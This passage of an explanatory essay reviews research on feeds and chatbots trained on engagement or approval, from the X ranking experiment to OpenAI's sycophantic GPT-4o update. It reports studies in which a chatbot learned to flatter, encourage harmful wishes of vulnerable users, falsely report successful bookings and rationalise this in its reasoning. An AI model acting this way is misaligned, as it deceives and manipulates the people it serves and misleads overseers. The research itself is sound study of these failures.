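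The program therefore learned to polarise people, although nobody had instructed it to. Its rewards were similar to those of a crude comparison policy, which sampled at random and then stuck with whatever worked best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that the program repeatedly settled on the harmful strategy when a harmless one was nearly as good. They acknowledge that their simulation is highly abstract, and its result depends on the polarising effect they built into it.

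### Which version of the user should count

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the theory to any AI system whose users can change. They write R for how highly a person rates what the system does and θ for the person's state of mind, which includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. A recommender that adds up engagement as it arrives is in effect maximising

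R(action 1; θ₁) + R(action 2; θ₂) + R(action 3; θ₃) + …

The person's state at the time, θ, determines how each action is rated, so the system can raise the total rating either by finding better actions or by changing θ so that ratings are higher. In one of the paper's examples, a user, Bob, does not want to see conspiracy theories, and the system loses 100 points for showing him one. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and the system then gains 100 points for each one it shows him. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him.

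Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for simple cases in which a user can change once, permanently and with certainty. If the best average reward after the change is higher than the best without it, a system that optimizes reward over a long enough period will always cause the change.

Carroll and colleagues show that making systems short-sighted does not remove every harmful incentive. Clickbait gets clicks immediately but reduces trust later, so a system that optimizes only for immediate results will keep serving it, while one that optimizes over a longer period may stop. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer time horizons.

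They also compare eight rules for deciding whose ratings should count, and all eight have flaws. Five of them show the range:

| Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The user at each moment | The system gains by making users easier to please |
| The user at the end | Any manipulation passes if the user ends up endorsing it |
| The user at the start | People cannot properly change their minds |
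| The user as they would have become without the system | The system cannot help anyone improve beyond that |
| Every possible version of the user, compared with the system doing nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

The choice is partly moral. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look welcome. If Bob had disliked mathematics until a tutoring program won him over, few people would object. Someone who started following conservative activists on X may likewise say they learned something, and a survey that finds their opinions changed cannot show whether they were misled.

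Carroll and colleagues say that a system influences its users if their preferences develop differently than they would have if it had done nothing. The X experiment comes close to testing this directly, provided the chronological feed counts as doing nothing. Saying that a system has an incentive to influence its users is a stronger claim, because it requires that every strategy that best achieves the system's objective influences them.

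The X study does not show that X's system plans in this way. Gauthier and colleagues measured what the feed did to people, and their results would look the same if it had simply put the most engaging post first each time. Activists write engaging posts, users follow the activists, and those users then keep seeing the activists' posts. The system doesn't need to predict what users will click on next month for this to happen. X's 2026 ranking model, which scores posts one at a time, fits this simpler account. The model could still favor longer-term engagement if its weights were tuned for retention, but evidence of that would have to come from inside the company.

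### The case for blaming people

Many researchers doubt that feeds have much political effect, and until the X study the largest experiments supported this view. During the 2020 American election, academics worked with Meta to change the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports that users whose ranked feeds were replaced with chronological ones for three months spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and more untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Yet their political knowledge, polarisation and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

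Other experiments in the same project removed reshared posts or showed people less from sources that shared their politics, as in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023). These changes did not shift attitudes either. In the Niskanen Center's interview *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, Guess accepts that some conservative Facebook users are in a bubble but doubts that the algorithm is to blame for polarisation.

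Zhang Yuze, a lecturer in Beijing, makes the broader case in *Algorithms are Never the Culprit for Tearing Society Apart*. He cites a Reuters Institute review that found echo chambers, where people hear almost only their own side, to be rare. A British estimate puts 6 to 8 per cent of the public in partisan news echo chambers, and he argues that they are there mainly by choice. People who get news through search engines and social media tend to come across more varied sources, because the software shows them things they would not have looked for. He also argues that American polarisation began long before modern feeds, when politicians and activists moved apart and the public followed, and that it has risen with income inequality.

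The X study itself provides some of the best evidence that users' own choices matter. Among Democrats, conservative posts made up 5.4 per cent of political content in the chronological feed and 9.3 per cent in the ranked feed. Among Republicans and independents, the figures were 52.4 and 54.2 per cent. The difference between the two groups is more than ten times the difference between the two feeds.

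Zhang Yuze also relies on an experiment by the sociologist Chris Bail, who paid committed Democrats and Republicans on Twitter to follow an account that reposted messages from the other side. After a month they had generally become more extreme. This result counts against the idea that feeds divide people by hiding opposing views, and suggests that adding such views is a poor remedy. It also weakens the wider claim that feeds are harmless, because people's opinions changed when their feeds did. Kasirzadeh and Evans cite the same research as the basis for their polarising rule.

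### Echo chambers among simulated users

If people sort themselves into camps, they should do so even on a platform with no sophisticated ranking. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built such a platform at the University of Amsterdam with 500 users, each simulated by a language model from a profile based on American survey data. The users could post, repost and follow one another.

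The users soon divided by party. In the average network, about 92 per cent of ties were between users on the same side, a score of −0.84 on a scale where −1 means that every tie is within a party and 0 means an even split. A tenth of the users had at least three-quarters of all followers. More partisan users also attracted slightly more followers, although the correlation was only 0.11.

Larooij and Törnberg attribute this to reposting. People repost what provokes them, their followers begin following the original author too, and those new ties determine what the followers see next. On this account, an echo chamber can form without software that ranks posts by engagement.

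The basic version did contain a simple recommender, though. Each timeline had ten posts, five from followed accounts and five popular ones from strangers. The variant that showed strangers' posts newest first, regardless of popularity, is a better test. Attention became much more equal, and the most-followed user had an average of 56 followers instead of 203. But partisan sorting did not fall, and the link between extremity and influence grew stronger, perhaps because extreme posts stood out more. Of the six remedies tested, only promoting posts that scored well on empathy and reasoning clearly weakened that link, and even then about 87 per cent of ties were within a party.

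Simulated people may be more partisan than real ones. *LLMs generate structurally realistic social networks but overestimate political homophily* (2024) compared networks generated by language models with published data on real ones, and found that the models consistently exaggerated people's tendency to connect with their own side. On Twitter, for example, ties across party lines were 47 per cent rarer than chance would produce, but the models predicted an even larger gap. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) reports that, in a similar simulation with 100 users, slightly more sorting in the starting network turned mostly mixed contact into something like an echo chamber. Larooij and Törnberg got the same broad pattern with two other language models and present their findings as a starting point for further work.

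Even if the simulation is right, it shows only that echo chambers can form without a recommender, not whether a recommender makes them worse. In the mathematical model in *Segregation Before Polarization* (2026), software recommends posts by similarity of opinion, and the recommendations themselves sort people into like-minded groups. Echo chambers could form in both ways on a real platform. The Amsterdam study also measured who followed whom and did not test whether anyone's opinions changed, whereas Gauthier and colleagues found that opinions did change.

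### How the results fit together

The Meta and X experiments conflict less than they appear to. Guess and colleagues took people off a ranked feed they already used and found no change in their attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues found the same when they did this on X. Only the X study also put people onto the ranked feed, and those people's opinions did change. Guess and colleagues could therefore be right that removing the ranking does little, but this doesn't show that the ranking never had an effect.

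Experiments in which people quit a platform fit this reading, because quitting also cuts them off from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues note that quitting Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. Quitting during the 2020 election lowered users' reported net votes for Trump, though the result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

Facebook and Instagram in 2020 may also have differed from X in 2023. In a comment for Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi calls the two sets of findings complementary. He thinks X's algorithm promotes whatever is engaging, which in that place and year happened to be conservative content. An algorithm that amplified both sides equally might push some people left and others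 right, which averages alone would not show.

Much of the sceptics' case concerns polarisation, and the X study supports them on this point because hostility between the parties did not rise. But a feed can shift opinion in one direction without making people dislike each other more. The sceptics are also right that what people see depends heavily on whom they choose to follow. On X, though, the ranked feed affected those choices, so a user who chooses to follow an activist may have first seen the account through the algorithm.

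Changing what a feed shows can also slightly affect hostility between parties. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. Their five alternative algorithms promoted constructive posts, reliable news or material that both parties might value. Together, the algorithms narrowed the gap between people's feelings about the two parties by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. An earlier experiment on X, which moved hostile partisan posts up or down, found an effect of 2.1 degrees after ten days. Both effects are small, but the gap has grown by only about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades. The Meta experiments may have found no effect partly because a chronological feed doesn't select for anything that would reduce hostility.

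These experiments all changed the feeds of only a few thousand people, so politicians and activists had no reason to post differently, the way the Polish party said it did after Facebook's 2018 change. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a whole platform adopted their algorithms. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates how an online debate would look under other feed designs. It finds that a chronological feed consistently makes the debate as a whole less segregated, an effect that surveys of individuals could miss. The Amsterdam simulation found no such improvement.

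It is also unclear whether anyone at X wanted users to move to the right. The experiment took place after Elon Musk bought the company but about a year before he endorsed Trump. Gauthier and colleagues think the effects depend partly on the owner's preferences, but they cite research showing that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, under different owners. This makes it more likely that the original tilt was a side effect of pursuing engagement. It does not show what Musk intended later, or whether he would have corrected the tilt if he had known about it.

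## Chatbots trained on their users' approval

A chatbot writes its own replies, whereas X's feed can influence its users' opinions only through posts that somebody has written. The chatbot's developer can also train it on whether users liked its replies. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT whose training relied more on users' approval, and began withdrawing it three days later because the chatbot had become sycophantic. Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, even when they are wrong or need different advice.

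### The update of 25 April 2025

The fullest account is OpenAI's own, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions.

The underlying model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had launched in May 2024. To make an update, the company starts with a model that has already learned to continue text and trains it on examples of ideal replies. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes the higher-rated replies more likely. The signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for behaviour (the Model Spec), and whether users like it. The result depends on how much weight each signal gets, as with the points in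 Facebook's 2018 formula.

The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a person from earlier chats) and more recent data. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

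The company had tested the changes one at a time, and each had looked like an improvement. In an invented example of how that can happen, a user wants to spend their savings on opening a café, and the model can send either a frank reply or a flattering one. The existing signals favour the frank reply by 0.30 points, and each of three proposed changes moves the balance 0.12 points towards flattery.

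| Changes included | Lead of the frank reply |
|---|---|
| None | +0.30 |
| Any one | +0.18 |
| Any two | +0.06 |
| All three | −0.06 |

The frank reply still scores higher than the flattering one when each of the three changes is tested separately, so training continues to reinforce frankness. With all three changes combined, the flattering reply scores higher and training starts to reinforce flattery.

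### Why the tests passed

OpenAI checked the new version in four ways before release, and none of them stopped it.

Results from offline tests, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. But none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a launch measured sycophancy, although some of its researchers were working on related problems. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users rather than with people who ask for advice and get flattery.

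OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users try the new version while others keep the old one. Those who tried it seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges these tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model to earn better ones. A good result was likely whether or not the replies had improved, so OpenAI could not learn from the test that the ratings were misleading.

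The best warning came from expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their vague unease against good numbers and launched the model, which it later said was the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong, and that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week.

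OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would give testers' impressions more weight, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even small updates. In the shorter statement, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help with replies that please people for a minute and hurt them later. But as the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories showed, a system that optimises over a longer period can also do better by making its users easier to satisfy.

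This is one of the clearer cases of drift. OpenAI says it starts from its Model Spec when it shapes a model's behaviour, and the Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy. The company also withdrew a version that its test users had liked. But OpenAI wrote both accounts, and it published neither the reward weights nor the usage figures. The rollback is also compatible with commercial motives as well as concern for users, because a chatbot that embarrasses its maker may eventually lose customers.

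### Manipulation learned from simulated users

OpenAI changed several things at once, so its experience can't show what the thumbs signal would have done alone. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had already isolated the effect of such a signal in a simulation. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model from Meta, talked to users played by other language models, which gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers retrained the chatbot on those ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

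They built four settings, with about 128,000 different opening situations between them.

| Setting | What pleased the simulated users | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about a personal problem | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish, and sometimes advise on how to carry it out |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Not hearing about the error | Report a successful booking, or steer the user away from booking |
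| Deciding whether to try something harmful | The pleasant short-term result of trying it | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Asking about politics | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model behaved well, apart from some cases in the third setting and a habit of agreeing with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of retraining and then grew more extreme. The researchers found the same pattern with Google's Gemma 2 models, which are up to about three times as large.

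In the first version of the experiment, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. This was unrealistic for conversations about personal problems, where many people would rather hear a hard truth. The researchers therefore divided those users into a vulnerable group, whose background descriptions presented them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and an independent group, who rewarded good advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to identify them from their descriptions and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still did so when the descriptions did not call them gullible.

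Suppose an independent user rates good advice 0.8 and encouragement 0.1, while a vulnerable user rates them 0.4 and 0.9. Training on these ratings would favour giving good advice to the independent user and encouragement to the vulnerable one.

| Policy | Average rating with 2% vulnerable users |
|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | 0.116 |
| Advise everyone well | 0.792 |
| Encourage only the vulnerable | 0.802 |

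The third policy raises the average by only 0.01, but it loses nothing with the other 98 per cent of users, so a training process that keeps raising the average will tend towards it. It is also hard to catch, because someone reading 100 randomly chosen conversations would have a 13 per cent chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

One of the two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was to mix ordinary safety examples into each round of training. This did little to reduce the harm, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Those tests were already poor at detecting the problem. Models that encouraged drug use often scored about the same as before training, and when 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, there was no difference in scores.

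The other remedy used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before retraining. This worked better, though no version of the filter was best in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from falsely reporting successful bookings, but the chatbot instead learned to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. In the settings about personal problems and politics, the filter removed much of the openly harmful material, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained.

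The team also let one of its models write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good. The researchers compare this to people finding reasons for what they already want to do, and caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

The users were all simulated, and the researchers decided in advance what would please them, just as Kasirzadeh and Evans had built a polarising effect into their simulated users. The experiment therefore can't show how many real users reward harmful replies. But the researchers did not program the chatbot to single out vulnerable users; it learned to do so through a fairly crude training method.

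### What writing adds to selecting

Recommender systems also retrain on users' reactions, so some of this could happen in a feed. But when Facebook's ranking began to favour angry posts, the Polish party's staff had to notice the change and write differently. Training changes a chatbot's writing directly, without anyone needing to notice or adapt.

A feed can only choose from a limited stock of posts, while a chatbot can write replies that score higher than any of them. The simple model of Facebook's feed suggests why this matters. In its worst case, where tempting posts tended to be bad for the user, the highest-scoring of 1,000 posts scored about 5.2 and was worth −0.4. If the same relationship held for a reply that scored 10, that reply would be worth about −0.8. Nobody has measured whether it holds at such high scores. Where pleasing replies are also good ones, the ability to write new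 text helps the user. For example, a chatbot can write an explanation that suits one confused student when no such explanation exists anywhere else.

A chatbot can also tailor its replies to one person. When developers pay people to rate replies, the model usually has no information about who the rater will be, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters on average. But users reveal a great deal about themselves as they talk, and a memory feature can carry this into later conversations. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a back door in software, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular cue. Here the cue would be a certain kind of user, who might have helped create the behaviour by approving of it.

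### Sycophancy in newer models

Sycophancy continued after the rollback. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that eleven leading models endorsed what users had done 49 per cent more often than people did. One of their tests, described in detail in the 2025 preprint, used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but on average the models told them they were not at fault in 51 per cent of cases.

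In another part of the study, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a more critical one. On seven-point scales, those who used the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were keener to use it again. If OpenAI had used its thumbs signal to choose between the two, it would probably have chosen the version that made people less willing to apologise. Because both groups talked to a chatbot, some of the difference may come from the critical version making people harder on themselves.

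In August 2025 OpenAI tried changing the objective. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores in training to reward less sycophantic ones. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early tests with real users, the rate of sycophantic replies fell by 69 per cent for free users and 75 per cent for paying users.

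That is a large drop, and it supports Wiener's view that a better objective can reduce harm under the same owner. But the new score is also a proxy. If the same kind of scorer judged both the training and the test, the model may partly have learned what that scorer misses. OpenAI also still uses people's preferences between replies as one of several signals for continuously training the software that decides which GPT-5 model should answer a question.

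Later studies find no steady improvement across the industry. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) tested three generations of Google's Gemini and found that average sycophancy scores rose from 1.43 in version 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), every model tested gave users more points in favour of their position than against it, and models released since 2024 showed no significant trend.

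Training against sycophancy can also go too far. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more prone to what it calls "wet blanket" replies, which are needlessly discouraging or moralising. A developer that penalises agreement has to distinguish flattery from agreement with a user who is right.

Chatbots now seem to turn down the most blatant requests for approval more often than not. Stürmer (2026), in an article that the Bulgarian broadcaster BNT republished, describes a test by researchers in Würzburg, who wrote 192 questions in which someone describes their own manipulative, selfish or reckless behaviour, defends it and asks whether it is all right. The chatbots objected in about nine cases out of ten. Some were more likely to agree in morally grey areas, such as whether a white lie to a partner is acceptable. The models were at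 least a year old by then, and each exchange was a single question and answer, whereas people often talk to chatbots for much longer.

### Whether approval is the cause

Researchers have often blamed sycophancy on preference training, the stage at which a model learns from people's choices between replies. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) checked this with three small models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. One test measures the average percentage of replies that validate the user, avoid direct guidance or accept the user's version of events without question.

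| Model | After learning to continue text | After example replies | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

The big increase in sycophancy came during training on example replies, before any preference training. The first column is less certain than the others, because a model at that stage often writes incoherent text and needs a different kind of prompt. Across three tests and three models, preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose most in its last training stage, which rewards answers that software can check, going from 81.8 to 93.5 per cent. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) also finds that sycophancy is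 present in most model families before this later training begins, and that the later stages can raise or lower it.

These findings weaken the idea that chatbots flatter people simply because users rate flattery highly. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of training data may be more responsible than users' tastes. But this kind of preference training uses prepared pairs of better and worse replies, while OpenAI added ratings from people using the product. GPT-4o also became noticeably more sycophantic after the April update. The two results are consistent if most sycophancy comes from a model's training examples and a poorly weighted approval signal can add to it.

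### Covert and open persuasion

If chatbots can tailor their words to one person, they might also change that person's mind without the person noticing. The best test so far suggests this is hard. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without telling them it was trying to persuade them. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third did too, and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

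| Treatment | Change in attitude (standard deviations) | Change on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 points |

Velez and colleagues argue that studies which assign people to a persuasive conversation probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make its users discuss economic policy. A feed, however, can show people political content they didn't ask for. X's ranked feed moved several opinions by about five points in seven weeks.

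The effect of open persuasion may also fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI moved people's views by 12.9 percentage points immediately after a conversation, but by only 1.9 points when the researchers contacted them again in September 2026. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. If the 21 points in the other experiment faded at the same rate, about three would remain. Karthik Tadepalli argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that there is still no evidence of such persuasion outside experiments, although campaigns and intelligence agencies could use the technology.

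The covert chatbot argued against what people already believed, whereas a sycophantic one would have agreed with them. The experiment is therefore good evidence about a company that secretly promotes a policy, but it provides little evidence about sycophancy. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* is more relevant to that. It tested some chatbots that had been made more sycophantic than any of the ordinary models in the study, and found that they did not polarise people's choices.

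Averages can also hide the kind of harm that Williams and colleagues found in their simulation. If 2 per cent of people changed their answer by 50 points and nobody else changed, the average change would still be 1 point. There is no sign that this happened in the covert experiment, but a study of the general public is a poor way to find out what chatbots do to a small number of vulnerable people.

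### Allegations of serious harm

Some lawsuits against OpenAI concern serious harm to individuals. They followed high-profile cases, including reinforced delusions, a teenager's suicide and a murder-suicide. Yang and colleagues report that people have linked these cases to sycophancy.

Allegations in a lawsuit do not by themselves show that sycophancy caused the harm. Connecting a particular harm to training on approval would require the conversation, the model version that produced it, and a comparison with how another version would have answered. OpenAI holds much of that evidence. In its May 2025 account, the company said that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice and that this had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

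## Feeds built from what users say they want

The recommenders and chatbots described so far used people's reactions to learn what they want. Other researchers have asked people directly what living with these systems is like and what they would choose instead. Their studies are small or short, but they suggest that many people can get a somewhat better feed by describing the one they want, if they have help with the description.

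### How users describe the experience

*Algorithmic Alienation* sets out a four-part framework, ranging from a weaker sense of freedom to emotional alienation, and treats algorithmic alienation as separate from digital addiction and burnout. On this view, how often people use technology does not fully explain their alienation. Someone who uses a music app for twenty minutes a day could still feel that the app now decides what they like.

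*From algorithms to the self* (Arkan, Kanbay and Akçam, 2026) explored this experience in four focus groups, held in Turkish, with 20 people aged 18 to 50. Participants noticed that algorithms were steering them and felt that their choices were partly an illusion. They described losing the habit of making decisions and relying more on whatever arrived automatically. They also thought repeated exposure had shifted their interests, which left them less sure of who they were and somewhat detached. Some had begun to resist by searching for things deliberately or using platforms less.

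A study like this can establish that some people have the experience, and it can supply wording for a larger survey. It can't show how common the experience is, because 20 people are too few to represent Turkey, let alone social media users in general. It also can't show that algorithms changed anyone's interests, because interests change with age, work and friends, and the researchers had only people's own accounts of what they used to like. People in a focus group also hear one another's answers, so several may use a phrase about the illusion of choice because one person said it first. The same three researchers developed the theory and interpreted the discussions, so the match between the two supports the theory less than it would if another team had found it.

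For *Synthetic Social Alienation* (2025), researchers in Istanbul interviewed ten frequent social media users and identified related themes, including manipulation and dependence on platforms. They acknowledge that their argument makes a leap in assuming that alienated individuals add up to a fragmented society.

### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt's idea of being estranged from oneself describes this experience more exactly. In Frankfurt's terms, wanting a cigarette or another video is a first-order desire, and a wish about which such desires to act on is a second-order desire. His standard example is an unwilling addict, who takes the drug while wishing not to want it and is a "passive bystander to the forces that move him". Marx attributed workers' estrangement to an owner, but Frankfurt's addict can be estranged without anyone else being involved.

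Brown calls agreement between the two levels volitional alignment, and argues that authenticity also requires self-understanding. In one of Brown's examples, a lawyer chose her career to please her parents and would rather be a painter. She needs courage to act on that wish, but first she has to discover it, which might happen when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself as a lawyer.

Brown's complaint about feeds that learn from behaviour builds on the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that nobody can reliably infer people's preferences from their choices alone. Brown gives the example of a smoker, who may look the same to an onlooker whether they are enjoying a well-earned reward or feeling ashamed of having bought another pack.

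This argument is stronger against relying on clicks and viewing time than against relying on behaviour in general. Most participants in the screen-time experiment by Allcott and colleagues set limits on their own phone use. Setting limits is also behaviour, and it reveals a good deal about what they wanted to want. A platform could learn from such actions if it gave them enough weight.

Brown is more hopeful about self-understanding, as in the case of Ellie House, the journalist who came to realise she was bisexual through the recommendations she received. The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to learning about oneself from algorithms, because they generalise from groups of similar people, whereas Doyle thinks it is up to each person to settle what they believe and want. It would be odd, for example, to tell people one is angry on the grounds that a health band detected it in one's voice. Brown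 replies that the recommendations raised a question for House, which she answered herself rather than deferring to the software.

Brown wants platforms to give specific explanations for their recommendations. "Users like you watched this" is not very informative unless the platform says whether "like you" refers to the user's behaviour or their neighbourhood. Brown also sees a tension between control and discovery, since a listener who has to request every playlist is unlikely to request one for an identity they have never considered. As a compromise, a platform could tell people that their viewing resembles that of a particular group and ask whether they want more. But on a shared screen, that question could reveal something the user had told nobody.

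### A news feed for somebody else

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compared what Americans aged 18 to 24 said they wanted in a feed with what they engaged with. Participants first had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react instinctively. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts, according to how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources but did not engage with such posts significantly more.

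The study cannot show how common this gap is, because the researchers wanted to study how people make sense of the gap and excluded four people who did not have it. Twenty participants completed the second part, an interview of about an hour. Each chose one of three fictional people (a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative), said which values should guide that person's feed, and built the feed from 15 posts, leaving out any they disliked. For comparison, the researchers ranked the same posts by how much engagement they had originally received on Facebook.

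Two rankings of the same posts will overlap somewhat by chance. For instance, a random top five from 15 posts shares an average of 1.7 posts with any other top five. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement ranking less than random feeds did, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. So participants tended to push popular posts down or remove them, rather than just ignore popularity.

That result depends heavily on which 15 posts were used. The researchers deliberately mixed conspiracy theories and hyper-partisan pages with fact-checks and science, and the engagement ranking put less trustworthy sources near the top. If the popular posts had come from trustworthy sources, the same people might have ranked them in much the same way. The engagement ranking was also the same for everyone, whereas a real feed is personalized.

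Participants were also choosing for somebody else. Kim and colleagues did this to reduce the pressure to give respectable answers, but it may also have made people more high-minded, because they wouldn't have to read the fact-checks they prescribed. Eleven participants mentioned accuracy as a value and only five mentioned entertainment, but they might well want more entertainment in their own ideal feeds.

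The participants' feeds were about as politically mixed as the engagement ranking, which is encouraging because some researchers fear that people who can choose their feeds will create echo chambers by asking only for views they share. One participant put Fox News and CNN next to each other to avoid a constant stream of one kind of content. But the same caution applies here, because the feeds drew on a pool that the researchers had already balanced.

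Four participants built feeds much like an engagement-driven one. Two did so on purpose, thinking as a company would about how to draw people in or keep them on the site. The other two wanted their feeds to be educational and trustworthy but did not know which sources were reliable, so they ended up favouring posts that grabbed attention. Asking these two what they valued would not have helped, because they could already say what they wanted and had trouble identifying posts that fit.

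### Interviews about the ideal feed

In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) let people build their own feeds. Each participant first wrote a description of a feed they would like. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of two methods for producing a second description. One group answered a chatbot's questions, and the software turned the conversation into a description. The other group received short written guidance and wrote the description themselves.

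The chatbot asked about the purpose of the feed, then its topics, then the tone and quality of the posts. One participant had asked for news about "my community". The chatbot asked where that was, and the new feed focused on northeast Ohio. Another had asked for live scores without naming a sport and received mostly soccer. In the interview, this person named three American leagues and a martial arts competition, and much preferred the new feed.

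A language model scored up to 20,000 posts from Bluesky, a social network that lets people create their own feeds, against each description. Participants then rated the top 20 posts from both of their feeds, which appeared in random order. The researchers ran the experiment with 102 people, improved the interview, and ran it again with 400. These are the results for people who had the interview:

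| | First study | Main study |
|---|---|---|
| Posts approved, own description | 60% | 50% |
| Posts approved, after interview | 67% | 56% |
| Posts disapproved, own description | 20% | 28% |
| Posts disapproved, after interview | 13% | 22% |
| Preferred the interview feed overall | 40% | 48% |
| Preferred their first feed overall | 38% | 29% |

The two studies used different rating scales, so the lower approval in the main study does not mean its feeds were worse. In the main study, the interview gave people roughly one more post they liked and one fewer they disliked out of 20. This gain was modest, but the written guidance produced no clear gain. Many people who received the guidance could not think of much to add, and some could hardly tell their two feeds apart. People evidently benefited from answering specific questions, which they found no more demanding than writing.

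Both feeds came from users' own wishes, so the experiment does not show that people would prefer either to the ranked feed on X or TikTok. The first description always came before the interview, and participants may have guessed which feed they had worked harder on. They also judged both feeds in a single session, and may tire within days of posts they liked at first.

In the first study, people liked more of the individual posts after the interview but were almost evenly divided over which feed was better overall. Some interview feeds were repetitive. Others had so many requirements that hardly any posts qualified, and a Star Wars fan who added further requirements got posts that had nothing to do with Star Wars. The software scored each post separately and lacked the re-ranking stage that commercial platforms use to add variety.

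People who took the interview also rated even their first feed lower than people who had received written guidance rated theirs. Popowski and colleagues suggest that thinking about what they wanted had made them more demanding. A company that compared the two groups' average ratings could therefore conclude that interviews make feeds worse. As in Carroll and colleagues' theory, a system optimized only for ratings would have an incentive to leave out the interview, because people who have thought less about what they want are easier to please.

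### Whether stated wishes deserve more trust

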